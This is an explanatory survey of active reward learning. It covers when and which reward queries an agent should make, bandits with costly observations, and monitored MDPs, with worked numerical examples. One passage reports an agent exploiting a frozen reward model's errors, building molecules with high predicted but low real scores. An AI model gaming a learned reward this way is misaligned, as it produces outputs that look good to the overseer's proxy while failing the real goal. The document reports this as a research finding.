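# Query selection in active reward learning

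## What does it mean to query the true reward function?

Active reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program (the agent) learns what it should aim for by asking questions. The methods extend reinforcement learning, where the agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Ordinarily the agent receives these rewards automatically as it acts, but in active reward learning it has to ask for them. Each answer uses up resources, perhaps a person's attention or an hour of computing, so the agent has to choose which questions to ask.

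Rewards are missing because most tasks worth automating have no built-in score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrasted Atari games, which have a score, with tasks like ordering food or running a business, whose goals exist only in the intentions of the person who set them. They proposed that the agent learn a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, from a user's feedback and then train against that estimate. This assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which seems true for many tasks but not all. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions.

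The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Here the one thing it lacks is the true reward function, which it should maximise and can learn about only by asking.

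*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a household robot that collects food for a person. The robot moves on a grid, has four steps, and cannot pass through walls. It does not know which foods the person likes, but it can ask for a rating of any item. The state is the robot's square, a policy amounts to a route, and the return is the total value of the food it brings back. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes are worth considering, and both pick up the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot can choose between them by asking for ratings of just the apple and the corn instead of all four items.

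One formula from the same work recurs in much of the theory. The expected return of a policy π is

G(π) = Σₛ f^π(s) · r(s),

where r(s) is the reward of state s and f^π(s) is the expected (discounted) number of visits that the policy makes to it. The value of a policy is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and any belief about the rewards turns directly into a belief about how good each policy is.

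### Simulators, measurements and people

"True reward function" sounds like a fixed object that somebody could look up. Whether such an object exists depends on what answers the query.

In a simulator, the true reward function does exist. The designer of a benchmark writes it, hides it from the agent, and uses it both to answer the agent's queries and to grade the resulting policy. A source that answers from the true reward function is called an oracle, and most experiments in the field use one in place of a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used oracles in *B-Pref* because testing many algorithms on real people is too slow, and because nobody has access to a person's reward function to check the result against. They thought a perfect oracle was unrealistic, so they also built flawed ones. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others answer more randomly when the options are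 closer, give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, declare a tie when two clips are nearly equal, or skip a comparison when both clips are bad. The two learning algorithms they tested performed fairly well with ties and skipped comparisons, which even improved results over perfect answers on a hard task with a four-legged walker. Wrong answers often made both algorithms perform much worse.

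Oracles remain the usual choice. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a scripted oracle to label preferences in its simulated walking and manipulation tasks, which it describes as common practice. It also tests its method on real robotic tasks, where the method learned meaningful rewards from very little human input. A good score with an oracle does not establish how well a method will work with people's answers.

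In other tasks, querying the true reward function means running a slow simulation. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to modify molecules and to reduce the drag on a wing. The reward function for these tasks is known, since it is the output of a quantum-chemistry or airflow program, but computing its value at a given state takes seconds to minutes for a molecule and two to three minutes for a wing. The agent in the wing task needed about nine million reward values during training, which would take more than thirty years to simulate one after another. It ran about 3,000 simulations and took the rest of the values from a reward model.

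When a person answers the queries, the existence of a true reward function is an assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the standard approach as assuming that a utility function underlies the person's answers and, tacitly, that this function leads to the same best policy as the true reward. But people's answers can change even when the task's rewards do not. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people compared trajectories by training them or rewording the question. They suggest treating such judgments like survey responses, where the wording matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from the observation that people convey some aspects of a task better than others because they can only attend to so much at once. They attach to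 each query an explanation of what to look at, which improved the recovered reward in their user study. An oracle has no such limits, so experiments that rely on one will miss these problems.

### Questions and answer models

To learn from an answer, the agent needs an answer model: a statement of how probable each answer would be if a given reward function were the true one. The simplest model covers queries whose answer is a number. Lindner and colleagues write all of these in one form,

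y = c₁r(s₁) + … + c_N r(s_N) + ε,

where s₁ to s_N are the states in the query, the c's are fixed weights, and ε is Gaussian noise, a bell-curve error with mean zero and some variance σ². A query about the reward of a single state has one term with weight 1. A query about the return of a trajectory has a term for every state along it, each with weight 1 if there is no discounting. Giving one trajectory's states the weight 1 and the other's −1 asks by how much the first is better.

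People find it hard to give numeric rewards consistently, according to the 2023 survey. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) make the same point about robot motions in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. They taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf by showing the user two shots and asking which was better. Comparisons are easier to answer, but Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information.

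The standard answer model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ have returns R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), the probability that the answer favours τ₁ is

P(τ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)])).

The constant β measures how reliable the answers are. At β = 0 the answer is a coin flip, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the better trajectory approaches 1. With β = 1, a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95% of the time, so errors are most common when the rewards are close. Bıyık and colleagues instead use the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution.

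The formula depends only on the difference in returns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) concludes that comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of the reward, however many are collected, because adding the same amount to every option changes none of the answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this ambiguity for several kinds of data and gives a test for when it matters. If every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same best policies, the agent has no reason to tell them apart.

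A more serious worry is that people may not compare returns at all. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they judge how far each trajectory falls short of the best available decisions. The two accounts can predict different preferences, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' example of a driving game with −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. One short clip has the higher total reward, but in the other the vehicle makes the best possible decisions and has not yet collected as much. Bradley–Terry on summed reward predicts a preference for the first clip, while the alternative predicts a preference for the second. An agent that assumes the wrong account will draw wrong conclusions from honest answers. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), applying the logistic curve to human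 annotators also assumes that each option has a fixed underlying value and that differences in an annotator's bias follow a logistic distribution, independently from pair to pair. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with three-way comparisons, because the bias differences between first and second and between second and third must add up to the difference between first and third, and a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic.

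### Ask, update, ask again

Most methods share one loop. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what it believes before any answer. (It can be vague, or it can come from earlier tasks.) An acquisition function then gives every available query a score, for instance by how much information the answer should bring, and the agent asks the query with the highest score. When the answer y to query q arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

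P(r | q, y) ∝ P(y | r, q) · P(r).

The agent raises the probability of reward functions under which the answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round. When the budget runs out, the agent trains a policy on the average reward function under its final belief.

Suppose the agent's belief about the reward of a state has mean m and variance v, and it receives a numerical answer y with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let k = v / (v + σ²). The new mean is m + k(y − m) and the new variance is (1 − k)v. A very uncertain agent has k close to 1 and nearly adopts the answer, while a confident one barely changes its estimate. Lindner and colleagues extend this to whole reward functions with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar states probably have similar rewards, so a rating of one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

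With Bradley–Terry answers, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the agent has to approximate it. If the reward model is a large neural network, the agent must also track a belief over thousands of parameters or more. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses both problems. Its algorithm first trains the network on a few labelled comparisons, then picks out a small set of directions from the path that the parameters took during training, and keeps a Gaussian belief along those directions only. It then repeatedly computes a query, gets a label, and updates the belief until the budget runs out. Eberhard and colleagues train three reward models instead of keeping an explicit posterior, and use the models' disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty.

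Their experiments also show why the agent should keep making queries during training instead of making them all at the start. In one test, the agent built molecules to score well on a measure of drug-likeness, using a reward model that never changed after its initial training. The agent began building molecules much larger than any in the model's data and learned to exploit the model's errors, producing molecules with high predicted scores but low real scores. Regular new queries about the molecules the agent was building fixed this problem.

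### Two routes

A small example illustrates the update and can also be used to compare query rules. A robot must choose between two routes. The left route passes through states A and C, and the right route through B and C. The robot knows the map but not the rewards. Its beliefs about the rewards are independent Gaussians: A has mean 1 and variance 1, B has mean 0 and variance 4, and C has mean 0 and variance 9. The left route's expected return is 1 + 0 = 1 and the right route's is 0 + 0 = 0, so the robot goes left if it makes no query.

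It could easily be wrong. The left route's advantage is r(A) − r(B), since C counts equally toward both routes. Under the robot's beliefs, this advantage has mean 1 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, so there is about a one in three chance that the right route is better. The robot knows least about C, but C's reward doesn't affect which route is better.

Now let the robot ask one question and receive the answer 2, with noise variance 1. What it should conclude depends on the question.

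| Query, with answer 2 | A: mean (variance) | B: mean (variance) | C: mean (variance) | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 (1) | 0 (4) | 0 (9) | left |
| Reward of B | 1 (1) | 1.6 (0.8) | 0 (9) | right |
| Return of the right route | 1 (1) | 0.57 (2.86) | 1.29 (3.21) | left |
| Right route's return minus left's | 0.5 (0.83) | 2 (1.33) | 0 (9) | right |

When the robot asks about B directly, its estimate for B moves most of the way to the answer and it changes its route. When it asks for the return of the whole right route, it cannot tell which state the 2 came from. The update splits the credit in proportion to the prior variances, so C gets more than twice as much as B, and the robot still goes left. In the last row, C cancels out of the question. The answer raises the estimate for B, lowers the one for A, and correlates the two beliefs, so if B later turns out better than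 expected, A probably is too. If an oracle that never errs said only that the right route is better, that would also settle the choice, but the robot would not learn how much better it is.

### What counts as success

Grading the agent by comparing its reward model with the true reward function, state by state, can mislead, because the size of an error doesn't determine whether it changes the agent's choice. In the two-route example, if the robot overestimates C by 10, its model is badly wrong, but it still picks the same route. If the true rewards of A and B are 1 and 1.2 and the robot estimates them as 1 and 0.9, its model is nearly right, but it picks the wrong route.

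For this reason Lindner and colleagues mostly report regret, the return of the best policy minus the return of the agent's final policy, as a function of the number of queries. (Regret here measures the agent's performance under the true reward; the model of human comparisons above applies a similar idea to single clips.) If the truth is A = 1 and B = 3, going left has a regret of 2, regardless of C's value. In their simulated driving and swimming tasks, their method found better policies than the methods they compared it with, without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model overall. Lee and colleagues use a related measure, the agent's true return after a fixed number of queries divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

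Reward error can also mislead because some errors help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient training, which gradually shifts a policy's probability towards outputs that earn more than its current average. They proved that if the policy starts out likely to produce an output of middling reward, that output can gain probability and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scores this output low can then train a good policy faster than the true reward would. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single input and exact gradients, but their experiments with language models support the same idea. Measures that account for the harm of each error typically predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

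Some studies instead set a standard and count the queries needed to reach it. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random selection took an estimated 958 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, and the best selection rule took 413. That is a large reduction, but the standard measures how well comparisons are predicted rather than how well the agent acts. It may still be the best measure available with real people, since calculating regret requires the true reward function, which can't be observed directly in a person. A count of queries also treats every question as equally demanding and omits the work the agent does to reach a state before it can ask about it. Lindner and colleagues assume that acting in the environment takes few resources and only querying the expert takes many, but they acknowledge that this is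 not so in many applications.

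## When is observing a reward worth its cost?

The number of queries an agent makes does not show whether they were worth making. Judging that requires giving each query a cost in the same units as the reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at every step and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward for that action. Its score is the sum of all rewards, including those it did not see, minus c for each query. If the household robot brings home food that the person dislikes, the loss of reward is the same whether or not anyone rates the food.

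Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. An ordinary learning algorithm decides whether to keep exploring by comparing the estimated benefits, without considering the £5,000. At some point, though, it makes more sense to pick a treatment and stop paying for evaluations.

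### The price of an answer

The value of information is the agent's expected return when it acts with the answer minus its expected return when it acts without the answer. The agent should make a query when this value exceeds the query's cost. In the two-route example, the robot believes that A has mean 1 and variance 1, B has mean 0 and variance 4, and C has mean 0 and variance 9. Without any answer, it takes the left route, through A and C, and expects a return of 1.

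Suppose it could learn B's reward exactly before setting out. It would switch to the right route whenever B turned out to be above 1, and it would gain r(B) − 1 by doing so. Otherwise it would go left as before and gain nothing. The average gain is

E[max(0, r(B) − 1)] = 2φ(0.5) − [1 − Φ(0.5)] ≈ 0.40,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation for A, where the robot switches if A turns out to be below 0, gives about 0.08.

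| Exact answer about | Chance that the robot switches | Value | Value minus cost of 0.1 | Value minus cost of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16% | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.42 |
| B | 31% | 0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| C | 0% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

At a query cost of 0.1, only B is worth asking about. At a cost of 0.5, no query is worthwhile, because even learning the rewards of both A and B would add only 0.48. The robot knows least about state C, but learning its reward would add nothing, so C isn't worth asking about at any cost.

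These values change as the robot gets answers. If B turns out to be 1, the routes look equally good, and the value of knowing A rises from 0.08 to 0.40. The values also grow with the number of trips, because the robot can use the same answer on every trip. Over two trips, knowing B is worth 0.79, enough to justify a query cost of 0.5.

### Bandits that hide their payouts

Most of the theory concerns multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each of n rounds the agent picks one of K options, called arms, and each arm has an unknown average reward. In the version that Krueger and colleagues study, the agent sees the reward only if it pays c. They measure regret over all the rounds instead of just for the final policy:

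Regret = E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 if not.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as n^(1/2). With paid observations it grows as n^(2/3). A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the average rewards of two arms differ by a small gap Δ. Because rewards are noisy, telling the arms apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses only Δ, so finding the better arm loses about 1/Δ. Sticking with the worse arm for all n rounds loses nΔ. The hardest gap is where these two losses are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), and the loss there is n^(1/2). With paid observations, each observation costs c however small the gap is, so telling the arms apart costs c/Δ². The two losses are then equal at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3),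 and the regret is c^(1/3)n^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the regret over a million rounds with c = 1 is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Krueger and colleagues took the rate at which regret grows with n from earlier theory. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) that the factor c^(1/3) is also unavoidable, so no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Multiplying the query cost by eight therefore only doubles the worst-case regret, because a sensible agent queries less often.

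Under the best schedule, the agent queries every round up to some point and then never again. If it skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and less time left to use an answer, so a query that was not worth its cost before cannot be worth it now. The hard part is choosing when to stop. For arms with rewards of either 0 or 1, dynamic programming gives the exact answer, but with K arms and n rounds it has to consider on the order of n^(2K) states. That is about 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

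### Why one-step estimates stop too soon

Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent stops querying too early if it considers the value of only one more answer at a time and stops when that value is less than c. A single noisy answer rarely changes which arm looks best, so its estimated value is close to zero even when a series of answers would be well worth its total cost.

In the two-route example, a robot that values answers one at a time can miss a large gain. Suppose it will make 100 trips and, before the first, can buy answers about B for 0.2 each, but the answers have a noise variance of 100. One answer barely changes its estimate and is worth about 0.07 over all 100 trips, so the robot buys none. Twenty-five answers would be worth about 20 in total and cost 5.

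Krueger and colleagues' remedy is the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates m̂, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best one, and the agent pays for a query only if

c · m̂ < α · (expected regret from committing to the current best arm now),

where α is a constant that the user sets. For 0-or-1 rewards they use m̂ = 2[(T + 1)Δ̂]², rounded up, where Δ̂ is an arm's estimated shortfall and T is the number of observations of that arm, and they take the smallest value over the rival arms. If the closest rival trails by 0.2 after nine observations, m̂ is 8. At a cost of 2 per query, changing the agent's mind would then cost about 16, and the agent goes on asking only if α times the expected loss from committing is larger than that.

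In tests with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competitor, but it was more robust across the two costs. Some competitors ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. On a six-armed problem with a cost of 2, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than an algorithm with a stopping time fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to its setting, which matters because nobody can tune a stopping time on a problem they haven't faced yet.

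Tucker and colleagues later developed rules with proven guarantees. The simplest, Fixed-N, chooses the number of queries m before the game starts. Asking m times costs cm, and a good bandit algorithm that has seen m rewards loses at most about b/√m per round afterwards, for some constant b. Minimising the total over n rounds, cm + nb/√m, gives m = (nb/2c)^(2/3), so a game eight times as long calls for four times as many queries. Fixed-N reaches the best possible rate, but it asks just as often when one arm is obviously better. Their Worth-it-Width rule adapts to the observed rewards and stops querying once no other arm could plausibly beat the chosen one by more than a threshold. This threshold is proportional to (c/n)^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, because resolving a smaller difference would cost more than it could save.

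Under a third rule, Delta Max Regret, the agent queries whenever the answer would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than the query cost c. In two-armed tests, this rule beat the older mind-changing heuristic when the gap between the arms was larger or the game longer, but did worse with small gaps and short games. The mind-changing heuristic committed earlier and picked the wrong arm much more often, which loses little reward when the arms are nearly equal. Delta Max Regret also works when the options change from round to round, as on a news page with new readers and articles, where the agent may need to start querying again when an unfamiliar case turns up. On data from Yahoo's front page, with query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, it earned about as much per round as a regression model that had seen all the data at no query cost. Fixed-N did poorly there because it requested more labels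 than it needed.

All of these guarantees assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives the first algorithm for paid observations with guarantees both in that case and when an adversary chooses the rewards.

### States that every policy visits

In an environment with multiple states, the agent has to decide which state's reward to observe as well as when to stop observing. A highly uncertain reward can still be irrelevant to choosing a policy, as C is in the two-route example. In the formula for expected return, a state s contributes its reward times the expected number of visits. If every policy visits s equally often, this contribution is the same for all of them, so learning r(s) improves the agent's estimate of its return without helping it choose a policy. Krueger and colleagues give the starting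 position in chess as an example, since each game passes through it exactly once.

The argument holds only under two conditions. First, the reward of s must carry no information about other rewards. If C and B were similar foods, a rating of C would shift the robot's estimate of B and could change its route. Second, the agent must be unable to avoid the state by declining the task. A robot that could stay at home would benefit from knowing whether C was terrible.

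Krueger and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for how many times to query each state-action pair (an action taken in a particular state):

N(s,a) = k · E · VOI[r(s,a)] / c.

E is the number of episodes left, k controls how readily the agent queries, and VOI is the value per episode of knowing the reward exactly. To estimate VOI, the algorithm samples environments from the agent's beliefs and compares an informed agent with an ignorant one. In the greedy version, the informed agent knows only one more reward than the current agent. In the omniscient version, the informed agent knows every reward, and the ignorant agent knows every reward except the one in question. With ten trips left, a cost of 0.5 and k = 1, the greedy version gives about eight queries for B, two for A and none for C.

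The formula is a heuristic. It uses the value of an exact answer although the agent will get noisy ones, and it leaves out what the agent gives up to reach the state. That omission can reverse the order of the queries, because in this setting the agent can ask only about what it has just done. To see B's reward, the robot has to take the right route, which it expects to be worse by 1. Suppose it has three trips, exact answers and a query cost of 0.1. Asking about A on the first trip costs 0.1 and is worth 0.17 over the remaining two. Asking about B costs 1.1 and is worth 0.79. B becomes the better single question only when there are at least five trips. (An agent that can ask about places it has not visited avoids this problem.)

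The agent sees which states its actions lead to whether or not it queries the reward, so learning how the environment works incurs no query cost. It can therefore sometimes do better by exploring the environment first and then deciding which rewards to query.

Krueger and colleagues tested their rules over 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. One environment, the "long-Y", was a ten-state path that forks only at the end, so only the last two states are worth a query. The value-of-information rules did best there because they skipped the unavoidable states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, the same rules collected higher returns but spent so much on queries that they did worse overall than a simpler method, which asks about every state-action pair the same number of times and picks that number by simulating the rest of the run. At the higher cost, never asking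 did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation. Their value estimates used a single sampled environment at a time, which made the agent ask too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful.

### Why optimism never asks

Schulze and Evans show that well-tested principles for exploration in reinforcement learning don't tell an agent when to query a reward. An optimistic agent plans as if each uncertain reward were as high as it could plausibly be. Because it treats the rewards as known, it sees no benefit in querying them to offset the cost, so it never asks. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it plans as if one reward function drawn at random from the posterior were true. An agent that uses plain trial and error learns to avoid asking, because acting and asking always scores exactly the query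 cost c less than taking the same action without asking.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, these methods work because the agent sees the reward whenever it acts, so it can learn about an uncertain action just by trying it. Krueger and colleagues still used Thompson sampling to choose actions, but they needed a separate rule to decide when to ask to see the reward.

Schulze and Evans instead combine both decisions into a single planning problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Each state consists of the agent's position in the environment and its current beliefs. If the agent acts without asking, it sees a blank in place of a reward, and its beliefs about rewards don't change. If it also asks, this costs c and moves it to a state with updated beliefs, from which it can expect to do better. The return of the best plan already includes the value of information, so it needs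 no separate formula. This also solves the one-step problem, since a plan can include 25 queries in a row.

The number of possible beliefs is far too large for an exact solution, so Schulze and Evans started from BAMCP, an existing algorithm that simulates many possible futures and builds a search tree of the promising ones. BAMCP converges to the best possible plan if it can run enough simulations, but in practice it rarely queried the reward. Beyond the edge of its search tree, it estimates returns with quick simulated runs called rollouts. A simple learner, trained only on rewards from the real environment, chooses the actions in these rollouts. The simulated agent therefore incurs the query cost without using the answers, so queries appear worthless. As a result, the real agent doesn't query, and the simple learner never gets the data it needs to improve.

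The paper's algorithm, BAMCP++, avoids this circularity by letting the simple learner keep learning inside each simulation, over repeated simulated episodes. The simulated agent can then use the rewards it has queried. BAMCP++ also averages several rollouts before it extends the tree from a given point, so that one unlucky rollout does not rule out querying.

The first test had two arms that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, a query cost of 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. With 200,000 simulations for planning, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return of an agent that knew the better arm but had the cost of three queries deducted. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. BAMCP++ still queried too rarely in short games. With 12 rounds, an ideal agent would query, but the query is worthwhile only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards, which it does in few of the simulated futures.

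Schulze and Evans then compared it with two rules that need less computation: a version of the mind-changing heuristic and a rule that queries each state-action pair on its first N visits. In their "late fork" environments, the agent makes its only choice at the end of a path, so it should query only there. In the "early fork" environments, the choice comes at the start and every later reward matters. The best possible return in a fork environment equals the number of episodes.

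| Test | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random environments and on all the fork tests with 30 episodes, but the first-N rule did better on all the fork tests with 50. In the largest test, BAMCP++ had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before. Extra episodes also help the simple rules, because they leave more time to make up for the reward lost to indiscriminate queries. The tests also suited the first-N rule, since all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N worked everywhere. BAMCP++ takes so much computation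 that Tucker and colleagues, whose games ran to 100,000 rounds, left it out of their main comparison.

### Replacing an expensive reward

When the reward comes from a slow simulation, the practical question is how much of the computation a learned reward model can take over. Eberhard and colleagues applied a method called ACRL (actively learning costly rewards) to molecules and aircraft wings. The agent trains on the reward model's predictions. During this training, an acquisition function regularly selects some of the states the agent has visited, the simulation computes their true rewards, and the reward model trains again with these included.

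Eberhard and colleagues report speed-ups of about 3,000 times for the wing, 50 for building molecules from scratch and 6.25 for improving existing molecules. These figures are ratios of predicted rewards to computed ones, not measured running times. They also appear to leave out the initial training data. For building molecules from scratch, the roughly 4,000 computed rewards all come from ten rounds of 400 new labels, but the reward model had already trained on a dataset of about 134,000 molecules. The saving holds where such a dataset already exists, but a project that had to compute those labels itself would save much less.

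ACRL does not weigh whether a query is worth making. The user sets the query schedule, and the acquisition function selects only which states to label. The results show why weighing this would help. In the wing design task, an agent whose reward model never changed barely improved on the starting design, so the new labels were clearly worth having. In the task of improving existing molecules, the agent could make only five changes to each molecule and never got far from the initial data. There, after about 4,000 quantum-chemistry calculations, it did no measurably better than an agent with a fixed reward model.

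Other methods request a reward when a signal such as low confidence suggests it is needed, instead of assigning a cost to each request. In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025), the agent requests the true reward when it has little confidence in the predicted reward or in its choice of action, and otherwise uses the prediction. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does assign a cost to each request to a person, and aims to make requests only when learning stalls or goes backwards. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling to language models, choosing which labels to acquire during reinforcement learning. Such signals are much easier to compute than the value of information. But low confidence in a predicted reward is a poor guide when the reward cannot affect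 the decision. For example, a robot that asked wherever its predictions were least certain would start with C.

### When the agent must act to see the reward

So far the agent could see any reward by accepting a penalty. Often it has to do something first, such as switching on a sensor or waiting until a supervisor is in the room. Monitored Markov decision processes cover these cases by adding a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The agent's return is the sum of both kinds of reward, including the environment rewards it never sees. A fixed penalty c per query is the special case in which the monitor has an "ask" action with a reward of −c.

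*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which has a cost. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be highly valuable, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it sees no reward, it never lowers its expectations, and it keeps collecting the small coin forever.

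Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the least-tried combination falls too far behind, the agent goes straight to it, using separately learned values that measure how quickly it can get there. Those values depend only on where the agent goes, which it can always observe. If the agent can reach every combination and has some way to make every reward visible, this strategy is certain to find the best policy eventually. It was tested in several environments with five kinds of monitor, including one that hid rewards at random, one operated by a button and one that offered a choice of experts who were not always available. It was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs. However, the agent also seeks out rewards that could not change the policy.

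Some rewards may stay invisible whatever the agent does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. This alone would stop the agent from investigating anything new, so they set aside some episodes in which it tries to make unseen rewards visible and earns a bonus that shrinks with each failed attempt. They proved the first bound for this setting on how many steps the agent can act noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large when the monitor that reveals rewards works 5% of the time as when it always works. The method beat that of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. When the agent knew in advance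 how an unreliable monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. However, an agent that assumes the worst will never take an excellent option whose reward it cannot see.

Both methods count visits to individual states, so they work only in small environments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) instead uses neural networks, in a simulated room where a robot waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 when it chooses to observe its reward. When a learned reward model predicted the unobserved rewards, the robot soon stopped observing and went on watering correctly. A version that treated each unobserved reward as zero never stopped observing, and a version that discarded unobserved steps kept observing whenever it watered. Both made this mistake because watering a dry plant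 unobserved seemed to earn nothing, while watering it observed earned a net 0.8.

A reward model can also generalize to places where the agent can never observe a reward. When only the left half of the room had a monitor, the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. But the robot could not use queries to check the model's predictions in the unmonitored half, and those predictions can be wrong. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti, which should not be watered, in the unmonitored half only, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants.

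As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the models in which it did worst. They tested this in a room where the robot could learn about cacti in the monitored half but met some unfamiliar plants only in the other half. For the unfamiliar plant that the ordinary robot watered most, the cautious policies cut watering to about a fifth of the ordinary robot's rate, though that rate varied widely between runs. The cautious policies watered the familiar plants 16% to 30% more often than the ordinary robot did.

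## Which query tells the agent most about the reward function?

Once the agent has decided that a query is worth making, it still has to choose which one. Calculating the value of information for every candidate is often too slow, so many acquisition functions instead measure how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward function, regardless of how the agent will use that knowledge.

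### Queries with numerical answers

When the answer is a number, the simplest score is the predictive variance, which is the variance of the agent's belief about the quantity in the question. For a single state this is v, the variance of its reward. For a query that combines several states with weights c₁ to c_N, it is

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ Cov[r(sᵢ), r(sⱼ)].

Information gain also takes account of noise in the answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a Gaussian belief with variance v is ½ ln(2πe·v). An answer with noise variance σ² shrinks v to vσ²/(v + σ²), so the entropy falls by

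½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

In the two-route example, with a noise variance of 1, asking about C gains 1.15 nats, asking about B gains 0.80, and asking about A gains 0.35. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about C, even though C lies on both routes and the answer cannot affect which one it chooses. If the robot can also ask about whole routes, it asks for the return of the right route, which gains 1.32 nats because the answer depends on both B and C. It still doesn't ask how much better the right route is than the left, because that question gains only 0.90 nats, although a criterion aimed at the robot's behaviour would rank it first.

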